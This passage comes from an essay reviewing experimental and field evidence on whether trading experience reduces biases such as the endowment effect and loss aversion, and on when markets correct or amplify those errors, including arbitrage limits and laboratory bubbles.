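List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, concedes that his earlier answer rested on statistical assumptions and describes an experiment that needs fewer of them. At a card show near Chicago in September 2007, he chose 60 people who made no trades in a typical month and who promised to come back for two more shows. All of them took the swap test. He then gave 30 of them a bundle of cards and memorabilia worth about $25, chosen with local dealers to be items the dealers would want. These 30 also got a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made. The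 other 30 got neither the bundle nor the tickets. He assigned people to groups by the hour they came to the table.

List repeated the swap test in December and February with new items. These are the numbers who swapped:

| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 3 of 30 (10%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| Left alone | 4 of 30 (13%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |

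This is the best evidence that experience itself changes people, because the two groups began alike and List, not the collectors, decided who would trade. He cautions that the groups were small and that the people he had rewarded for trading all winter may have thought he wanted them to swap.

His design also differs from an ordinary market in that the lottery tickets rewarded every trade, good or bad, whereas a real market rewards only good ones. The experiment therefore shows only what happens to people who are given an extra incentive to trade.

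The University of Chicago's *Trading changes how brain processes selling decisions* (2016) describes a study in which List, Ali Hortaçsu and several colleagues scanned the brains of professional and inexperienced traders while the traders decided how much they would pay for goods and how much they would accept for them. When selling, the professionals had less activity in the right anterior insula, an area that researchers link to pain and to anticipating losses. The two groups didn't differ in the areas linked to buying or to liking a product.

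The researchers then paid people with no trading experience to sell things on eBay for two months. About 20 trades were enough to shrink their endowment effect and make their scans look more like those of the professionals.

The insula is active in many kinds of task, so the scans don't prove that selling used to hurt. But the finding fits List's result that experienced people differ from others mainly in the prices they ask. It also bears on whether the Cornell students who wouldn't sell their mugs were avoiding a real loss or making a mistake. If the pain of parting with things fades after 20 sales, a novice who turns down a good price to avoid that pain is probably overestimating it. But trading may instead change what people care about, in which case the novice and the veteran are both right about themselves. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

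### Fear of the trade itself

List suggests that experienced people swap more readily because they are more certain of what things are worth to them, an explanation close to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. In *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"* (2009), published the next year in *Econometrica* under another title, Engelmann and Hollard doubt this about mugs and chocolate bars, since years of swapping baseball cards can't teach anyone how much he likes chocolate. It is also odd that a person should need six trades a month, typically for years, before he can say which of two things he would rather have.

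A trader may have two kinds of doubt. Choice uncertainty is not knowing which of two things you would prefer. Trade uncertainty is worry about the deal itself, such as the fear that the other person knows something you don't, that you will offend somebody by giving away a present, or that the exchange will be more trouble than it is worth. If the two items are nearly equal in value to you, as experimenters try to ensure, a slight worry of this sort is enough to make you keep what you have.

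Trade uncertainty would also explain why people learn so slowly. People who worry about trading do it only when the gain is large, so they miss the trades with smaller gains that would show them that trading is safe. Everyday shopping doesn't help much, because most of us buy things often but rarely sell them.

To test this, Engelmann and Hollard brought 74 students, most of them studying economics, into a laboratory in Martinique. In each of three practice rounds, every student received one of two goods at random and had five minutes to walk around and bargain. The goods were coffee or rice in the first round, crisps or cola in the second, and a notepad or a pen in the third.

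In half the sessions, the students could choose whether to trade, and they kept whatever they had at the end. In the other half, students had to hand back their good if it was the same kind they started with, so they had to trade to take anything home. In the second and third rounds, the experimenters also gave out more of one good than the other, so owners of the more common good had to find a partner quickly.

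Afterwards each student filled in a survey and received a rewritable DVD or a packet of copy paper in return. In another room, alone with the experimenter, they could swap it for the other item. Of the 38 students who had traded freely, 12 swapped, as did 17 of the 36 who had been under pressure to trade. Averaged across the two items, the swap rates were about 32% and 46%.

Both groups had handled the same goods for the same time, so they should have been equally sure of their tastes. Among the free traders, those who had traded most in practice swapped no more often in the test. Three of the ten who had traded two or three times did so, as did three of the ten who had never traded. Engelmann and Hollard conclude that people can lose the endowment effect quickly, but that a free market is "a rather poor teacher".

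The two groups differed by only five swaps, which by Engelmann and Hollard's own calculation just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The students under pressure may also have concluded that the experimenter liked people to trade. Engelmann and Hollard reply that this would support their main point, since wanting to please an experimenter has nothing to do with whether you prefer the DVD or the paper. That is true, but then the experiment would not show that the students had learned anything they could use outside the laboratory.

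Their account makes sense of List's later results. The collectors with lottery tickets and the people whom the Chicago team paid to use eBay were all under some pressure to make trades they would otherwise have skipped, whereas people who are afraid of trading can stay out of an ordinary market.

Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that much of the endowment effect comes from people misunderstanding the experiment. When they explained the procedure thoroughly and let people practise, the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. Others have had trouble repeating this. FORRT's *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2015 attempt by Dietmar Fehr and colleagues in which the gap remained. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* reports that the effect also appeared outside student samples, for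 lottery tickets in representative surveys of 4,000 American adults.

### Professionals who look too often

Card dealers could be free of the endowment effect and still make other mistakes. In 2002, List reported that professional card dealers showed a pattern he called "more is less". People who are shown only a set of good cards value it more highly than other people value the same set with a few poor cards added.

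Haigh and List (2002) tested people from the Chicago Board of Trade, an exchange where people buy and sell contracts for the future delivery of goods such as grain, for a bias called myopic loss aversion. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and myopia here means judging an investment over short stretches of time. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper, *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, in 2005.

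Haigh and List used a bet that makes the bias easy to understand. For each dollar you stake, you have one chance in three of winning $2.50 and two chances in three of losing the dollar, so on average you gain about 17 cents. If you play once, you will probably lose. But if you play three times and look only at the total, one win puts you 50 cents ahead. You end up behind only if you lose all three, which happens about 30% of the time.

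Suppose that losses weigh 1.4 times as much as gains for you. A single bet brings an average of 83 cents in winnings and 67 cents in losses, but those losses feel like 93 cents, so you refuse. Three bets together bring an average of $1.39 in winnings and 89 cents in losses, which feel like $1.24, so you accept. Anybody who weighs losses between 1.25 and 1.56 times as heavily as gains would also refuse each bet on its own but accept all three together.

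Haigh and List recruited 54 traders at the exchange and 64 students at the University of Maryland. Everyone had 100 units to stake in each of nine rounds. A unit was worth one cent to a student and four cents to a trader, and the median trader earned about $40 for 25 minutes. Half the people in each group bet one round at a time and saw each result. The others chose one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

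In Haigh and List's experiment, students staked an average of 51 units when they saw every result and 62 when they saw combined results, while professional traders staked 45 and 75. Haigh and List had expected the traders to show little of this bias, but it was more than twice as large in them as in the students. The bias persisted when people bet the money they had won earlier in the experiment.

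The study's "traders" included clerks and other exchange staff, though the researchers found no difference between the kinds of job. When participants saw only combined results, the traders staked reliably more than the students. When participants saw each result separately, the traders staked slightly less than the students, but this could have been chance.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since people who saw fewer results also made fewer decisions. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) separated the two in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, which tested professional currency traders in their own line of work. A technology company invited the traders to try a new trading platform, and none of them knew they were in a study. For two weeks they could put a notional £1,000,000 into a fund that followed the US dollar, and the company gave them credit worth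 one five-hundredth of their profit. The average trader earned about £1,010. All of them could trade at any time, but some saw the price change every second and others saw a new price only every four hours.

By the last two days, the traders who saw prices every four hours had 36% of their money in the fund, compared with 27% for those who saw every movement. The first group's profits were 53% higher, but this isn't separate evidence, because Larson and his co-authors had designed the fund to rise over time, so whoever held more of it was likely to earn more. They also warn that the price rose far more than they intended in one of the weeks.

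Nobody had told the traders how the fund worked. Traders in the second-by-second group, who saw 1,555 prices on average, may have thought the fund was riskier than traders who saw 14 did. In that case, the two groups disagreed about the fund, and loss aversion need not explain all of the difference in their behavior. This doubt doesn't apply to the Chicago experiment, where everybody knew the odds.

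The traders' years of experience made no reliable difference in the currency study. This bias might explain why American shares have returned about 8% a year after inflation over the past century, compared with about 1% for nearly riskless securities. If investors check their shares too often, they see many small losses and demand a high return for putting up with them.

Losses also affected people trading for real money at the Chicago exchange. *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Bathala, 2005), a summary of another study, reports that these traders were highly loss averse. Those who were losing bought contracts for more than the previous price and sold them for less.

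### Selling shares

Economists call the habit of selling winning investments too soon and holding on to losing ones the disposition effect, and Terrance Odean documented it among private investors in 1998. Suppose you bought two shares at $50 each, one is now worth $60 and the other $40, and you have to sell one to raise cash. Many people sell the $60 share, because selling the other would turn a loss on paper into a real one. But you paid $50 for each whichever you sell, so all that matters for your profit is which share will do better from now on. In many countries, selling the loser would also reduce your tax bill.

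Several studies have found that more experienced investors show less of the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning stocks too early and hold losing ones too long. List counts these studies among the results that broadly confirm his own. But experienced investors may show less of the bias because they learned from trading or because less able investors quit. Amit Seru, Tyler Shumway and Noah Stoffman followed individual investors for years and found that some improved as they traded, while others discovered they were bad at it and stopped. Comparing veterans with beginners while ignoring those who quit therefore overstates how fast investors learn.

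The evidence is mixed. *Transferring cognitive talent across domains to reduce the disposition effect in investment*, a 2021 experiment, measured the disposition effect before and after training. Participants with trading experience improved no more than the others, and in three of the sessions they showed a stronger bias than those without any. The experiment included many such comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance.

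*An Endowment Effect Study in the European Union Emission Trading Market* found that, among companies trading carbon permits, those with more trading experience showed less of the endowment effect. Its method is less direct than List's, because it infers what a company would pay from the company's previous transactions, whereas List could watch a person accept or refuse a swap.

Managers of large funds have more practice at selling shares than almost anyone. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) compared their trades with random alternatives. For each share a manager bought, it compared the share's later performance with that of others the manager could have bought. For each share sold, it made the same comparison with another share the manager owned and could have sold instead.

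Akepanidtaworn and colleagues examined professional managers whose portfolios were worth $573 million on average. The managers made purchases that beat random alternatives, but they would have done better if they had chosen what to sell at random.

Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies* (2025), a summary of an online seminar by Thaler and Alex Imas, who co-wrote the study, explains that the managers seem to have focused on what to buy and used a shortcut for what to sell. They looked at the shares that had risen or fallen most, since those stand out on a list. Among these they sold the ones they were least attached to, usually the ones they had owned for the shortest time. But their good results came from their recent purchases, so they were selling their best ideas. Their attachment to shares they had long owned looks like the endowment effect, even though they trade all the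 time.

### Paying too much

The winner's curse is an error that large companies have made in auctions. Suppose an oil field is worth $10 million, though nobody knows it, and geologists at five companies estimate its value at $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million. The average estimate is right. If each company bids 90% of its estimate to leave room for profit, the most optimistic one wins with a bid of $12.6 million and loses $2.6 million. A company that thinks clearly will bid much less, because it knows it will win mostly when its geologists have overestimated the field's value.

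Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, an extract from their new edition of Thaler's 1992 book *The Winner's Curse*, show how to produce the error in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid is well below the jar's value, but the winner nearly always pays too much. Engineers at Atlantic Richfield were the first to notice the same problem in the oil business. In the 1950s and 1960s, sites where the company won drilling rights kept yielding less oil than expected. Thaler and Imas say that publishers bidding for a sensational memoir also overpay, as do sports teams bidding for a star player. American football teams that trade other assets for the first choice of new players are disappointed more often than not.

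The engineers did work out what was happening, so experience can expose this error too. But they had to be willing to check their forecasts against the fields they won, and a company learns what a field holds only long after it has bought the rights.

For the new edition, Thaler and Imas also repeated the main experiment of each chapter, and according to Markus' Academy the anomalies held up, including the endowment effect and preference reversals. This is strong evidence that the original results weren't flukes, but it doesn't show how much experience helps, because most of the original experiments tested people with no special experience.

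### When experience seems to help

| Bias | Who was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment effect | 74 card dealers and 74 other visitors to a show | Dealers and frequent traders swapped nearly half the time, infrequent traders 7% of the time |
| Endowment effect | 60 collectors who didn't usually trade | After five months, 55% of those encouraged to trade swapped, and 21% of the others |
| Endowment effect | Novices who sold things on eBay for pay | Smaller after two months |
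| Endowment effect | 74 students in Martinique | 46% swapped after practice under pressure to trade, 32% after free practice |
| Myopic loss aversion | 54 people from the Chicago exchange and 64 students | Stronger among the professionals |
| Myopic loss aversion | 151 professional currency traders | Present, with no reliable difference by years of experience |
| Disposition effect | Private investors | Usually weaker with experience, partly because poor traders quit |
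| Selling the wrong shares | Managers of large funds | Bought better than chance, sold worse than chance |
| Winner's curse | Oil companies, publishers, sports teams | Experts overpaid at high stakes |

Frequent trading seems to matter more than a long career for avoiding biases. The number of trades people made each month predicted who would swap at List's card show, but years in the market predicted nothing there or in the currency study.

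Experience has also reduced bias more in people who swap one object for another than in people who bet. Engelmann and Hollard suggest this is because someone who has traded many cards can learn that trading is safe, while gambling stays risky however often one does it. The Chicago traders were used to risk, but each loss still made them less willing to take the next bet.

Feedback helps if it exposes the mistake, but often it doesn't. The currency traders who saw a price every second had far more feedback than their colleagues and did worse. They could see how the fund was performing, but not that checking it so often made them too cautious. Fund managers watch the shares they have bought but have little reason to follow those they have sold, so they may never find out which ones they should have kept. This could be why the managers bought well but sold badly, though the study didn't test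 it.

Biases can persist even in professional golfers. Penguin's page for the new edition of *The Winner's Curse* lists them among the people in whom anomalies survive, even when they are putting for millions of dollars. The best players in the world hole putts for birdie, one stroke better than the expected score, slightly less often than equally difficult putts for par, which only avoid a worse score. Golfers practise for years and see at once whether a putt has dropped, but a missed birdie putt doesn't show them that they would have tried harder if they had been about to lose a stroke.

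In an interview with Graci in *Behavioral Economics, Then and Now*, Imas says that the endowment effect appears in the housing market, as one would expect, since a family that sells a house once in ten years gets little practice or feedback. He says the effect also appears among options traders, who trade often, with a lot of money at stake and plenty of chances to learn. Options are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price.

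## The view that markets pass on or enlarge error

Options traders and fund managers can stay biased after years of practice. Their markets might still set sensible prices if a few clear-headed traders corrected those prices by profiting from other people's mistakes. Economists who think that markets pass errors on accept that this sometimes happens, but they argue that many markets lack the conditions for it, and that in some markets a clear-headed person does better by joining in the mistake.

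Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler asked in 1985 what those conditions are. *The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets* (1988), a reprint of their paper, opens with Shel Silverstein's poem about a boy who swaps a dollar bill for two quarters because two is more than one. He then swaps the quarters for three dimes, the dimes for four nickels and the nickels for five pennies, thinking he has gained each time. His preferences are transitive, since he always wants more coins, and he could not be used as a money pump, but he ends up 95 cents poorer. Thaler calls such people quasi-rational, meaning that they try to do well but make predictable mistakes.

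### What it takes to cancel a mistake

Some prices stay wrong even though many people know they are wrong. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets*, imagine that a famous brand of aspirin is identical to a shop's own brand but costs twice as much, because some customers wrongly think it works better. An arbitrageur would like to buy the cheap tablets and sell them in the famous brand's bottles, but trademark law forbids it.

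A trader who spots an overpriced stock can sell it short. He borrows a share, sells it for $100, buys one back for $60 after the price falls, returns it to the lender and keeps $40. Nobody lends out aspirin for short selling, and nobody knows when customers will notice that they are overpaying for a brand name. Sensible shoppers can save money by buying the shop's own brand, but this doesn't help the shoppers who keep overpaying.

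Thaler, in *The End of Behavioral Finance*, an article from 1999, lists what a market needs if rational investors are to cancel a mistake of this kind. Suppose that shares X and Y are worth the same, but quasi-rational investors think X is worth more. The two shares will have the same price only if:

- the quasi-rational investors don't control too much of the money
- selling short costs nothing, so that rational investors can push down the price of X
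- only rational investors sell short, because the others would otherwise sell Y short whenever the two prices were equal
- the truth about X and Y becomes clear to everybody by some date
- rational investors can wait until that date.

Shares meet these conditions better than aspirin does, but the economist Robert Shiller argued in 1981 that even the stock market as a whole is often wrong. A share's price is in effect a forecast of the dividends it will pay. A good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts, because events nobody could foresee affect the outcome but not the forecast. For example, someone who knows a coin is fair will always predict 50 heads in 100 tosses, but the actual number will vary. Shiller found that share prices moved much more than later dividends could justify.

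Thaler takes seriously the contrary evidence that professional fund managers do worse on average than funds that simply hold the whole market, and that a manager who does well one year is no more likely to do well the next. If mispriced shares were easy to find, professionals ought to profit from them. He answers that prices can be hard to predict without being right, just as a drunk's path across a field is unpredictable but not rational.

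### With the crowd or against it

Suppose 1,000 people drive to work by one of two equally good roads, and the road with fewer cars is quicker. Three hundred always take the coast road because they wrongly believe it is shorter. The other 700 take whichever road is quicker, so 500 end up on the inland road and 200 on the coast road. Each road then carries 500 cars, as it would if nobody held the wrong belief.

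Suppose the same people are choosing between two messaging apps, and each wants the one that most other people use. Three hundred choose the worse app because they like its advertisement. Some of the others know it is worse but join anyway to reach the 300, and everyone who joins gives the rest another reason to join. The better app may end up with no users.

Economists call the drivers' choices strategic substitutes, because each person has reason to do less of something when others do more of it. The choices of app are strategic complements, because each person has reason to do more of something when others do. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in the 1980s that the same number of irrational people can have very different effects in the two cases. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, add that the cases differ in how much people lose by making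 a mistake.

A small example shows both effects. Four shops each charge $10 for an umbrella. Their costs fall, and if all four responded sensibly, each would charge $6. Three keep charging $10. If prices are complements, the fourth shop wants to price near the others, so its best price might be $6 plus three-quarters of the amount by which the others' average exceeds $6. If prices are substitutes, its best price might be $6 minus three-quarters of that amount.

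| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best price for the fourth shop | $9 | $3 |
| Average price of all four | $9.75 | $8.25 |
| How far the other three are from their own best price | $1.25 | $5.25 |

With complements, the sensible shop hardly lowers the average, and the others lose so little money by their mistake that they have little reason to correct it. The sensible shop lowers the average much further with substitutes, where the others' mistake is expensive.

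### Four firms and a cut in the money supply

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested these ideas with money illusion, the habit of judging money by its face value rather than by what it buys. In an earlier study by other researchers, people read about two graduates who both earned $30,000. Ann got a 2% raise in a year without inflation, and Barbara got a 5% raise in a year when prices rose 4%. Ann gained more buying power, but 64% of people thought Barbara would be happier.

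Money illusion may also explain why donations to a large Dutch charity rose by about 11% in the year after the euro replaced the guilder. A euro was worth 2.20 guilders, so people who halved the number of guilders they usually gave and donated that many euros were giving 10% more.

In Fehr and Tyran's first experiment, groups of four people acted as firms. In each round, they chose prices between 1 and 30 at the same time. A firm's profit depended on its own price and the average of the other three, and a table gave the profit for every combination. A player who could guess the others' average only had to look down one column for the highest profit. Prices were complements, so players generally wanted to charge more when they expected the others to.

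Some groups had tables of real profits, which reflected what the money would buy. Other groups had tables of nominal profits, which they had to divide by the average price of the other firms to get real profits. For example, if the others charged 15 on average, a player's best price might be 27, with a nominal profit of 600 and a real profit of 40. Dividing a whole column by the same number doesn't change which entry is largest, so the best price was the same in both tables.

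Halfway through the experiment, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds and gave everybody new tables. The equilibrium average price fell from 18 to 6, while equilibrium real profits stayed the same. Fully rational players would have moved to the new equilibrium prices at once.

Groups with real tables adjusted fairly quickly. Groups with nominal tables took much longer, and Fehr and Tyran report that their incomes fell by roughly half while prices were away from equilibrium.

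To find out how many players were confused themselves, Fehr and Tyran replaced three of the four with computers that always made the best reply. They told the human player this and showed her what the computers would do. Prices then fell very quickly with either table. So most people understood the nominal tables well enough, but with human opponents they kept their prices high because they expected others to do the same. General nervousness about other people can't explain why prices stayed high with nominal tables, because the groups with real tables also had human opponents.

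Players in that experiment eventually reached the right prices, so Fehr and Tyran designed another game, in which a group could settle permanently at either of two sets of prices. The low prices gave the highest real profits, while the high prices gave high nominal profits but low real ones. Groups whose tables showed real profits soon settled at the low prices, while groups whose tables showed nominal profits drifted slowly to the high ones.

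Several players in the nominal groups tried to lead the others to the good outcome by charging very low prices. This cost them money every round, and they gave up after several rounds. Nearly everybody who played against computers learned to find the good outcome. But a person whose opponents all make the same mistake may never see evidence that it is a mistake.

In a further experiment, Fehr and Tyran compared complements, where a player should follow the others' prices, with substitutes, where a player should move the opposite way. They kept real profits identical and changed only this feature. They first calculated how long a group of four would take to reach equilibrium after a cut in the money supply. If all four expected the average price to stay the same as in the previous period, the group would need 12 periods in both cases. If one of them instead foresaw what the other three would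 do, it would need 11 periods with complements and two with substitutes.

The substitutes groups did even better than this. Prices reached the new equilibrium almost immediately, and about 70% of players chose the equilibrium price straight away. In the calculation no player does that, because the backward-looking players stay near the old price and the clear-headed player goes well below the new equilibrium to compensate.

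Fehr and Tyran think that players reasoned more carefully with substitutes because mistakes were expensive, and that they expected others to do the same. In the first round after the cut, about twice as many players expected the equilibrium price with substitutes as with complements. If their explanation is right, the rules of an institution can make its members more or less rational. Sunder makes a weaker claim about market rules, since his random programs are no more rational under one set of rules than another.

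### Mistaking other people's hopes for knowledge

Fehr and Tyran's players wrongly feared that others would be confused. People can also make mistakes by overestimating others. Wishful thinking means believing that something is more likely because you want it to happen, and psychologists have found only weak evidence of it in individuals. They have much better evidence that people bet more money on outcomes they hope for, even when they judge the odds correctly. Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, examined what happens when others see those bets.

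They asked students to bet on which colour of card the experimenter would draw from each of 12 decks. In every deck, one colour earned the student a 50-cent bonus if it was drawn, whether or not the student had bet on it. The first group knew roughly how many cards of each colour the deck contained. Its members estimated the chances accurately but put 69% of their money on the bonus colour, although the decks gave them no reason to favour it.

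Another group learned only how the first group had bet. These students overestimated the chance of the bonus colour by 5.5 percentage points and put 83.5% of their money on it. They had reasonably, but wrongly, taken the first group's bets as evidence about the cards. A third group learned the first group's estimates instead of its bets, and made accurate estimates.

Seybert and Bloomfield found a similar effect in a small market. Four traders bought and sold a share worth $50 plus two random numbers, which could be negative. Two traders knew one number and two knew the other, so each could learn from watching the rest. Sometimes all four would get a bonus if the share proved valuable, and sometimes if it proved nearly worthless. As insurance against missing the bonus, a cautious trader should lean towards selling when it depended on a high value and towards buying when it depended on a low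 one. But prices ended $3.38 above the true value when traders hoped it was high, and 83 cents below when they hoped it was low. After trading, the traders' estimates of the value showed nearly the same gap.

Two of the eight groups accounted for about four-fifths of the difference in prices, and three groups leaned slightly the other way. If traders caught the error from one another, one would expect large differences between groups, but these differences also make the average size of the effect uncertain. The market was also unusual because a computer set the price and changed it by $1 with every trade. Seybert and Bloomfield suggest that double auctions might spread the error less. They also expect it to matter less when people hope for different things, as voters for two candidates do, than in the stock market, where nearly everybody hopes for a rise.

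### How a correct trader can lose

Investors who see that a share is overpriced seem to have good reason to sell it, but whether they do depends on the risks. If they go against the crowd and sell, their choices are substitutes and their trading corrects the price.

Suppose you work out that an airline's shares are worth $50 when the price is $40, so you buy some. Fuel might then get more expensive, leaving the shares worth only $30. Economists call this fundamental risk. The people who undervalued the shares might also become more pessimistic, pushing the price down to $25 before it recovers, which is called noise trader risk. Or the price may stay low because other smart investors don't notice the bargain for a year or are waiting for one another to act, which is called synchronization risk.

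Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give an example in which a trader is certainly right. Exchanges in London and Frankfurt sell identical contracts for German government bonds, at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. The contracts must end up worth the same, so a trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks if he can wait. To make both trades, he must deposit a total of 6,500 marks with the exchanges.

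Suppose he has 10,000 marks, and the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before it comes down. The Frankfurt exchange demands another 5,000 marks at once, but he has only 3,500 left. He has to close his position and loses 5,000 marks on a trade that would have earned him 5,000.

People who trade in this way mostly use money from clients who don't understand the trades and can see only the losses. Shleifer and Vishny point out that these clients may be rational to withdraw their money, since they can't tell a skilled manager with bad luck from a bad manager. But the losses come when prices are furthest from their true values, so clients may withdraw just when the fund could make the most.

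The fund then has to sell, and its sales push the price further in the wrong direction. In one of Shleifer and Vishny's calculations, an asset is worth $1 and costs 90 cents. Other investors become more pessimistic, which would lower the price to 80 cents if the funds had as much money as before. Because the funds have lost money and their clients withdraw more money, the price instead falls to about 76 cents.

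A year later something close to this happened to Long-Term Capital Management, a large American investment fund. The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell had long shared their profits 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch should have been worth one and a half times as much as Shell. At times the actual ratio had differed from this by more than 35%. The fund had bet $2.3 billion that the gap would close, but in the summer of 1998 this gap and others it had bet on widened. Although its bets had become more attractive, the fund could not raise more money and eventually had to sell.

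Some mispricings survive because investors can't find shares to sell short. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to 3Com's shareholders a few months later. Shareholders would get about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. On the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82. Anyone who paid $95 for a Palm share could have bought a 3Com share for $13 less and later received about one and a half Palm shares, plus a stake in a profitable company with $10 a share in cash.

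Newspapers reported the anomaly the next day, so ignorance can't have kept it going for long. Lamont and Thaler explain that most Palm shares belonged to private investors, who don't usually lend them. Even so, short sellers had at one point borrowed 148% of the available shares, which is possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. The prices still took months to return to sensible levels.

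When betting against an error is so risky, a clever investor may prefer to trade with the crowd. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that professionals mostly try to guess what the crowd will pay a few months from now. Hoare's, a London bank, knew that shares were overpriced during the South Sea bubble of 1720, but it bought them anyway and made more in two years than in the previous twenty. In a survey of American investors during the boom of 1999 and 2000, half thought the market was overvalued, but only a quarter of those expected it to fall. Their purchases and the crowd's were strategic complements, meaning that buying by either group gave the other more reason to buy.

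These cases don't show that mispricing is normal. Lamont and Thaler accept that most securities with an exact substitute are priced correctly relative to it. But most shares have no exact substitute. Pricing Palm against 3Com takes one multiplication, and if investors got that wrong, they may do worse on harder problems.

Traders with little money can also get around some of these limits. Ljungqvist and Qian (2014), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied small investors who research overvalued companies, bet against them and then publish their evidence. If the evidence is convincing, shareholders sell and the price falls, so the investors don't have to hold their bets until the market corrects the error on its own.

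### Bubbles in the laboratory

Nobody can prove that the American stock market was overpriced in 1999, because nobody knows what it was worth. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams avoided this problem in 1988 by creating a share whose value everybody knew. People traded it in a double auction for 15 periods. It paid a random dividend at the end of each period and was worthless after the last one.

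In a common version of the experiment, the dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, which averages 24 cents. The share is therefore worth $3.60 on average at the start, and 24 cents less after each dividend. The experimenters tell the traders all this, so nobody has inside information. If the traders were all rational, they would have little reason to trade, and prices would fall steadily with the share's value.

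Prices usually start at or below that value, rise far above it in the middle periods and collapse near the end. Sometimes they exceed the most the remaining dividends could pay. With five periods left, for example, a share can pay at most $3, so anyone who buys one for $4 and keeps it is certain to lose money.

Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott concluded that some participants in these markets don't fully understand that the share's value comes only from its dividends. Others may understand this and hope to sell to those who don't before prices fall.

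Nobody should pay more than 24 cents in the last period, so if traders expect no mistakes, nobody should overpay in the period before in the hope of selling later, and so on back to the start. This reasoning fails once traders expect somebody to make a mistake. Schoenberg (2007), in *Beauty is in the Eye of the Other Beholders*, doubts that riding the bubble is profitable even then. The dividends are fixed, so one trader's gains from trading are another's losses, and even the experimenters can't reliably predict when prices will turn. On average, a trader who buys below the known value and sells above it will do best. Schoenberg suggests that people follow the crowd partly because they see their task as guessing other people's opinions, and partly because they want to beat the other players.

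Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent bubbles. Schoenberg cites bubbles among small-business owners, company managers and securities dealers, and Fehr and Tyran report that professional stock traders produce them as often as students do.

Experience with the experiment itself does help. When the same group plays a second time, a bubble usually forms again, but the third time prices stay close to the share's value. Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore mixed novices with traders who had already been through two bubbles, and found that prices stayed near the true value if at least a third of the traders were experienced.

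Short selling also seems to help, as the theory predicts. Lucy Ackert and three colleagues gave nine traders two shares each and let them sell up to five more that they didn't own. Bubbles became smaller and rarer, and the average price across all sessions was very close to the share's value. But according to Schoenberg, bubbles have also occurred in experiments that allowed short selling.

### Are these markets too strange?

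Defenders of efficient markets reply that real investors trade all their lives, so the third round of the experiment is a better model of them than the first. They can also object that the share is unusual, since few real assets lose a fixed amount of value every period and become worthless on a known date. A beginner may reasonably assume that something called a share will keep its value. Schoenberg, who defends the experiments' relevance, says such differences have limited the influence of the experiments on economists' debates about bubbles.

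Good evidence supports the first part of this reply. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, repeated four well-known studies of laboratory share markets with 1,544 people in 166 markets. Only three of the 14 results that the original studies reported as statistically significant held up, and on average the new effects were 2.9% as large as the old ones. The finding that experience makes bubbles smaller held up, but claims about how emotions, self-control and the sex of the traders influence bubbles all failed. Much of what researchers had said about the causes of laboratory bubbles therefore looks unreliable. These failures concern what makes bubbles bigger or smaller, and give no reason to doubt that inexperienced traders produce them.

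Real investors may not resemble the third-round players. Fehr and Tyran point out that the same people rarely face identical conditions three times, and that nobody outside a laboratory tells them what a share is worth. Players who have seen two laboratory bubbles know when the next one has to end, but an investor who remembers the Palm episode doesn't know which company will be next or how long its shares will stay overpriced.

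Experience may also fail to help if people earn money by beating one another. Mark Isaac and Duncan James ran share markets in which participants' pay depended on doing better than average, and repeated play did not get rid of the bubbles. As long as the price keeps rising, a trader paid this way who refuses to buy an overpriced share falls behind everyone who does. Many fund managers are in a similar position, because clients compare them with their rivals and withdraw money from those who fall behind.

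## Whether prices follow the biased many or the unbiased few

In a bubble, a trader who knows that a share is overpriced may buy it anyway, so it is hard to tell from the price how many traders understand what the share is worth. Some experimenters have therefore used simpler assets that pay out once, soon after trading ends. They also test each trader for a particular error, then see whether the price ends up near the mistaken traders' valuation or near the true value.

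Many economists expect the market price to end up near the true value. Camerer (1990), in *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?*, describes their view that market discipline generally erases irrationality, or at least that irrational people don't determine prices. The second, more modest claim is the marginal-trader claim, which holds that the price can be accurate even if most people in the market are wrong, as long as the few whose bids and asks set it are right.

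Whether biased buyers distort a price depends partly on how much there is to buy. Suppose 100 people each want one copy of a board game that is worth $40 to all of them, but 17 of them wrongly think it is worth $50. If the shops have 50 copies, the price can't stay above $40, because only 17 people would pay more, so the mistake affects nobody. If the shops have only ten copies, the 17 compete for them and the price rises to $50.

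### Whoever values it most

Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000), in *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?*, studied base-rate neglect, the error people make when they hear a car alarm and forget how rare car thieves are. In their market, as Fehr and Tyran describe it, traders bought and sold shares in a company that paid 500 francs (the experimental currency) if it succeeded and 50 if it failed. In one treatment, the traders knew that the company had a 15% chance of success, and they saw a prediction by an analyst who was right 80% of the time.

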